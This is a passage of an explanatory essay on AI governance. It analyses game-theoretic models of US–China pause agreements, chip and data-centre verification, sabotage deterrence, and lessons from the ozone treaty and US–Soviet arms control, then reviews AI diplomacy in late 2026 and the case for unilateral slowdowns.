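The backfiring effect would not occur with the travel agencies in Tsoy's later model. As long as they do some safety training, they bring the chatbot up to the level that suits them, however little the provider has done. A legal minimum below that level changes nothing, because the provider could already leave the work to the agencies. In Laufer's model, by contrast, the specialist's costs rise steeply as it adds safety. Without a rule, it therefore adds about the same amount however much the developer has done, so a developer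 that does less ends up with a less safe product and loses revenue. The weak minimum protects the developer from that loss by forcing the specialist to add enough safety to meet it.

Which model fits better depends on whether a hospital or a bank can make up for a developer's neglect at a reasonable cost. A hospital may be able to stop a chatbot from giving bad advice about the hospital's services, but it has little chance of removing a frontier model's ability to break into other people's computers. A safety rule that applied only to the hospital would leave that danger with the organization least able to fix it.

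## Can governments restrain one another?

A national law can bind every company in a country, but it doesn't stop the government that passed it from exempting itself or changing the law. Congress could cap private AI research and exempt a Pentagon laboratory, or repeal the cap as soon as China seemed to be catching up. No court can force a nuclear power to honor an agreement, so an agreement between such states lasts only while each prefers to keep it.

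Suppose two countries in the prisoner's dilemma described at the start agree to hold back. They get 3 each if both keep the agreement and 1 each if both race. A country that races in secret gets 4 if it succeeds, but only 1 if its rival notices in time and races too. If the rival does so with probability $q$, cheating yields $4-3q$ on average, so keeping the agreement is at least as good once $q$ reaches one third.

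Such an agreement therefore depends on self-interest, since both countries prefer 3 to 1, and on reciprocity, since each holds back only while the other does. Verification determines $q$. The threat of retaliation must also be believable, because a country whose rival would never respond gets 4 by cheating even if inspectors catch it.

### What inspectors would have to check

The most detailed proposal for a pause is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited data centres and would have to make their research transparent.

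Outsiders can already check some of this, but the checks get weaker the closer they come to the models themselves.

| What to check | What outsiders can check now | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers' and sellers' records cover many of the most advanced chips | Smuggle chips, or make its own and declare too few |
| Data centres | Satellites can see large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Use many small sites |
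| Training runs | Very little without the operator's help | Label training as work for customers |
| Internal models | Almost nothing, unless the developer lets evaluators in | Keep the best model away from the evaluators |

A country can hide a small AI data center much more easily than a large one. A training run of $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month. They would draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about ten months and draw 14 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes. A satellite analyst could easily mistake that site for an ordinary factory.

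Small computing sites become more dangerous as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a system of verified limits on training runs, hardware and research. According to the paper, this system could become unworkable if such advances make training thresholds less effective, if control over hardware is lost, or if catastrophically dangerous models arrive before any agreement.

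Limits on research are harder to check than limits on training, because a researcher can have an idea without using any chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, but leaves open which research an agreement should forbid.

Inspection can also threaten the country being inspected. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to attack. An inspector who sees enough of an AI laboratory to rule out a secret project might also learn how to copy its methods or where to sabotage it.

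### How long would a cheater need?

Gan models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. If the leader stops and both kinds of progress continue at steady rates, the follower catches up after

$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}$$

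months, where $\delta$ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and $u$ is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If $\delta$ is about 13% and $u$ is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months, twice its original lag. If the gap in capability were twice as wide, it would need about 16 months, and if it were half as wide, about 8.

Suppose both countries now agree to stop capability research for three years and continue their safety research. In Gan's main example, each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race, while a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. Deterring cheating requires a 32% chance of detection, close to the one third in the simpler example. But cheating has to be detected before the follower catches up, which gets harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later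 progresses faster, even though the visible gap between the countries' models has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Payoff from complying, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Monitoring must intensify as the time to respond shrinks. After 18.9 months, it costs more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would rather race. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last at least until month 31.8, but if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. With a two-month delay between discovering cheating and restarting research, the agreement would end in month 10.9. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or much slower growth in computing power than Gan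 assumes.

Agreements are harder between countries that are more alike. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for in the main example.

A 32% chance of detection also means that a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost far more than the agreement is worth to either side. So a frightened government might still find the agreement too risky, even if it would deter a calculating rival from cheating.

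The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, including a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan instead uses the 80% risk that the model produces, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race in response to cheating. Its threat to race is therefore not credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the countries gain too little from the agreement, and it fails almost immediately.

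Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage once it passes the paused leader. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating in the main example, because the leader would restart with more computing power and still win. The dates are therefore a poor guide to how long a real treaty would last. The analysis more reliably shows that negotiators need to know how quickly a cheater could catch up, which they cannot infer from the current gap between the two countries' models.

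### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a deterrent that does not need a treaty. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's dash for superintelligence rather than accept defeat. It could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to cyberattacks against power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. If states expect this, they should be deterred from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists to some extent.

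Katzke and Futerman see the danger of attack as a reason not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the threat clearer and safer, for example by agreeing on which responses are more serious than others and building data centres far from cities. A state can threaten sabotage without trusting its rival or getting its consent, which is an advantage over a treaty.

But it is unclear what would lead a state to sabotage a rival's AI project. A nuclear launch is a single, obvious event, while AI can take over research gradually. Suppose a rival's superintelligence would do a state 100 units of harm, sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing it, and the resulting conflict would do 20 units of harm on average. The state gains from sabotage once it thinks the project has more than a 40% chance of success. The builder doesn't know any of these numbers, so it can't tell how far it can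 go before its rival acts.

Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states would also struggle to tell how close their rivals were to superintelligence. A state that missed a breakthrough would attack too late, and one that mistook an ordinary data centre for a threat might start a needless war. Better inspection would reduce both mistakes, so states that rely on sabotage would still need verification.

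Sabotage may also delay a state's AI development only briefly. A state can rebuild a data centre, and it may have copies of its models elsewhere. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme, as the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in 2011.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A country with nuclear-armed submarines can retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't need to strike first. But a state relying on sabotage must strike before its rival finishes its project, which gives the rival a reason to hide the work or hurry. Threatening sabotage is probably more useful as a backup to an agreement, where inspectors can tell both sides what is happening, than as a substitute for one.

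### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments later tightened this to a near-complete ban from 1996, gave poorer countries more time, and set up a fund to pay their costs. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

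The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to punish countries that stayed out. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members and agreed to restrict trade in products containing them. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more trade. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile.

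Restraint also cost little compared with its benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. Cutting CFCs was therefore worthwhile for the United States whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and American producers that expected limits at home wanted foreign competitors to face limits too.

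Some producers still cheated. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, began to rise after 2012. Scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported the increase in 2018 and a year later traced about half of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. The discovery took about six years, which did limited damage because the ozone layer changes slowly, but an AI treaty that took that long to catch a cheater would be useless.

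An AI agreement could use something like the Protocol's trade penalties, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Member countries could refuse to sell chips to those outside. This would work well against a small country that wanted to host a reckless developer. The threat is weaker against China, because the United States already withholds its best chips. Selling those chips to China could be a reward for joining, but it would also help China catch up if the agreement failed.

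A harder problem is that AI has no equivalent of the substitute chemicals. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, but a country that gives up more capable AI loses the capability it wanted. Governments could try to base an agreement on less dangerous systems, such as specialised models for medicine, but these would not satisfy a government that wants a military advantage.

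### US–Soviet arms control

Superpower treaties are a closer match to AI, because the two sides feared each other and each would have gained by cheating. The limits they agreed to depended on what they could check. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Instead, they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from afar, and kept testing underground.

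The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while expanding its secret weapons programme. Another treaty that year limited American and Soviet missile defences, and both countries relied on satellites to check compliance. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar station near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to demolish the station. Satellites could detect it because it was enormous and took years to build.

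The United States and the Soviet Union began routinely inspecting sites in each other's countries only after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Gan explains that an American assessment of verification for START, the next major treaty, divided the work into gathering information, judging whether a violation mattered, and responding in time.

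Only a very large violation of START would have mattered. The treaty allowed each side up to 6,000 warheads, so a country that hid 50 more would still have faced nuclear retaliation if it attacked. Under an AI agreement, even a small violation might grow into a large lead if a secret project could use its own models to build better ones.

| Feature | Ozone treaty | US–Soviet treaties | An AI pause |
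|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | Some profit | Probably small once both sides had many warheads | Possibly a decisive lead |
| Easiest thing to detect | Chemicals in the air | Missiles and large sites | Large data centres |
| Time before cheating matters | Years | Usually years | Perhaps months |
| Main penalty | Loss of trade | The rival rearms | The rival restarts research |

Controlling AI still resembles controlling missiles in two helpful ways. Only a few countries matter, and the most powerful projects currently need enormous sites. But AI is harder to verify than missiles, because inspections could reveal how to build a system, and a system can be copied onto a hard drive. Even the missile treaties did not last. The 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it, and New START, the last limit on the two countries' long-range nuclear forces,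 expired in February 2026.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety but have not agreed to slow down. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use it to share testing methods and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

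A warning channel between the U.S. and China could stop one side from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack. But neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how advanced its models were.

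After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement restricts how armies use AI, so it does not slow AI development. It is also very hard to verify, because a foreign inspector cannot tell whether an officer considered a target or just pressed a button. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, although Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

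At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone stifle the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). This seems to rule out a global regulator, but perhaps not a deal with China alone, the kind of agreement Gan models. However, Bessent has described American technological leadership as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, a view that would be hard to reconcile with a pause.

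Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
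- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These aims would help with verification, since governments would learn what developers are doing by receiving incident reports and sending in experts. But they include no limit on speed and no penalty. Britain also intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so for now it is asking others to accept safeguards it has not written into law.

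Krasodomski (2026) notes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the compact depends on the two countries that lead in AI. In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), however, G20 ministers called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technology. The next test is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again.

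### Should one country slow down first?

People who want the United States to act first argue that its own developers create most of the danger and that it is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. Those who call unilateral rules pointless reply that China would catch up and build the same dangerous models. Gan's model allows a rough test of both arguments. The follower races whatever the leader does in every row except the last.

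| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when one country finishes | Chance if it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses the computing power to serve customers | 71% | 96% |
| Uses 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
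| Lets researchers use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Pauses for 24 months together with the follower | 7% | 79% |

The first column supports national action. When both countries race, the leader's own models account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk. A one-year pause by the leader alone reduces the risk nearly as much as a one-year joint pause, which brings it to 27%. For longer pauses, a joint pause is much better than pausing alone, because a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead.

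But this column assumes that the leader, the first country to finish, can end the danger from the follower's AI, perhaps by using its own AI to defend everyone. If it can't, the follower goes on to build equally dangerous models, and the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. People who disagree about unilateral restraint may really disagree about whether a careful leader could protect the world from a follower's dangerous AI.

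Sharing safety research also changes the answer. If the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the 94% would fall to 47%. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unilateral research could make every country's practices safer. The leader can publish such research without a treaty, though some of it might also help the follower build more capable models.

The type of national rule also matters. In Gan's model, forcing researchers to use older AI models makes a catastrophe more likely than an outright race does, because it slows the leader late in the process, when the AI models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. This rule resembles the waiting periods in SB 27 and in Amodei's proposal. Gan's version is simplified and may be stricter or looser than the real proposals, but legislators should check how a waiting period would affect the race abroad.

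How much a leader can slow down alone depends on the size of its lead. In Gan's earlier model, American developers would be collectively best off using only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research. But with a foreign rival six months behind, they would lose the lead after about 14 months at that pace, and they would need to use about 0.85% to stay ahead. If the gap in capability were only a sixth as wide, the model's catch-up formula implies that even if they halted completely, the rival would catch up in about four months.

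The best public evidence suggests that the American lead is closer to Gan's main case than to zero. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. China's disadvantage in chips appears to be larger. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC China was probably many years behind in making its own. The United States also tightened its export limits in November. Neither country knows exactly what the other has built in secret, so a government should not plan to use up its whole lead.

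With a lead of that size, unilateral rules could allow a safe pause of up to about a year, which makes them useful but not a replacement for an agreement. The United States could extend that pause somewhat by protecting its research better. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader raises the longest safe pause from 12 months to about 15.

However, a country that slows down alone uses up the lead that makes an agreement enforceable. If its rival draws close, it has less time to respond to cheating, so a later treaty would need more monitoring. That is a reason to prepare for verification before anyone slows down very much. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments start by tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and exchanging information with rivals about data centres and AI capabilities. The United States and China could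 do all of this while their companies continued developing AI at full speed.
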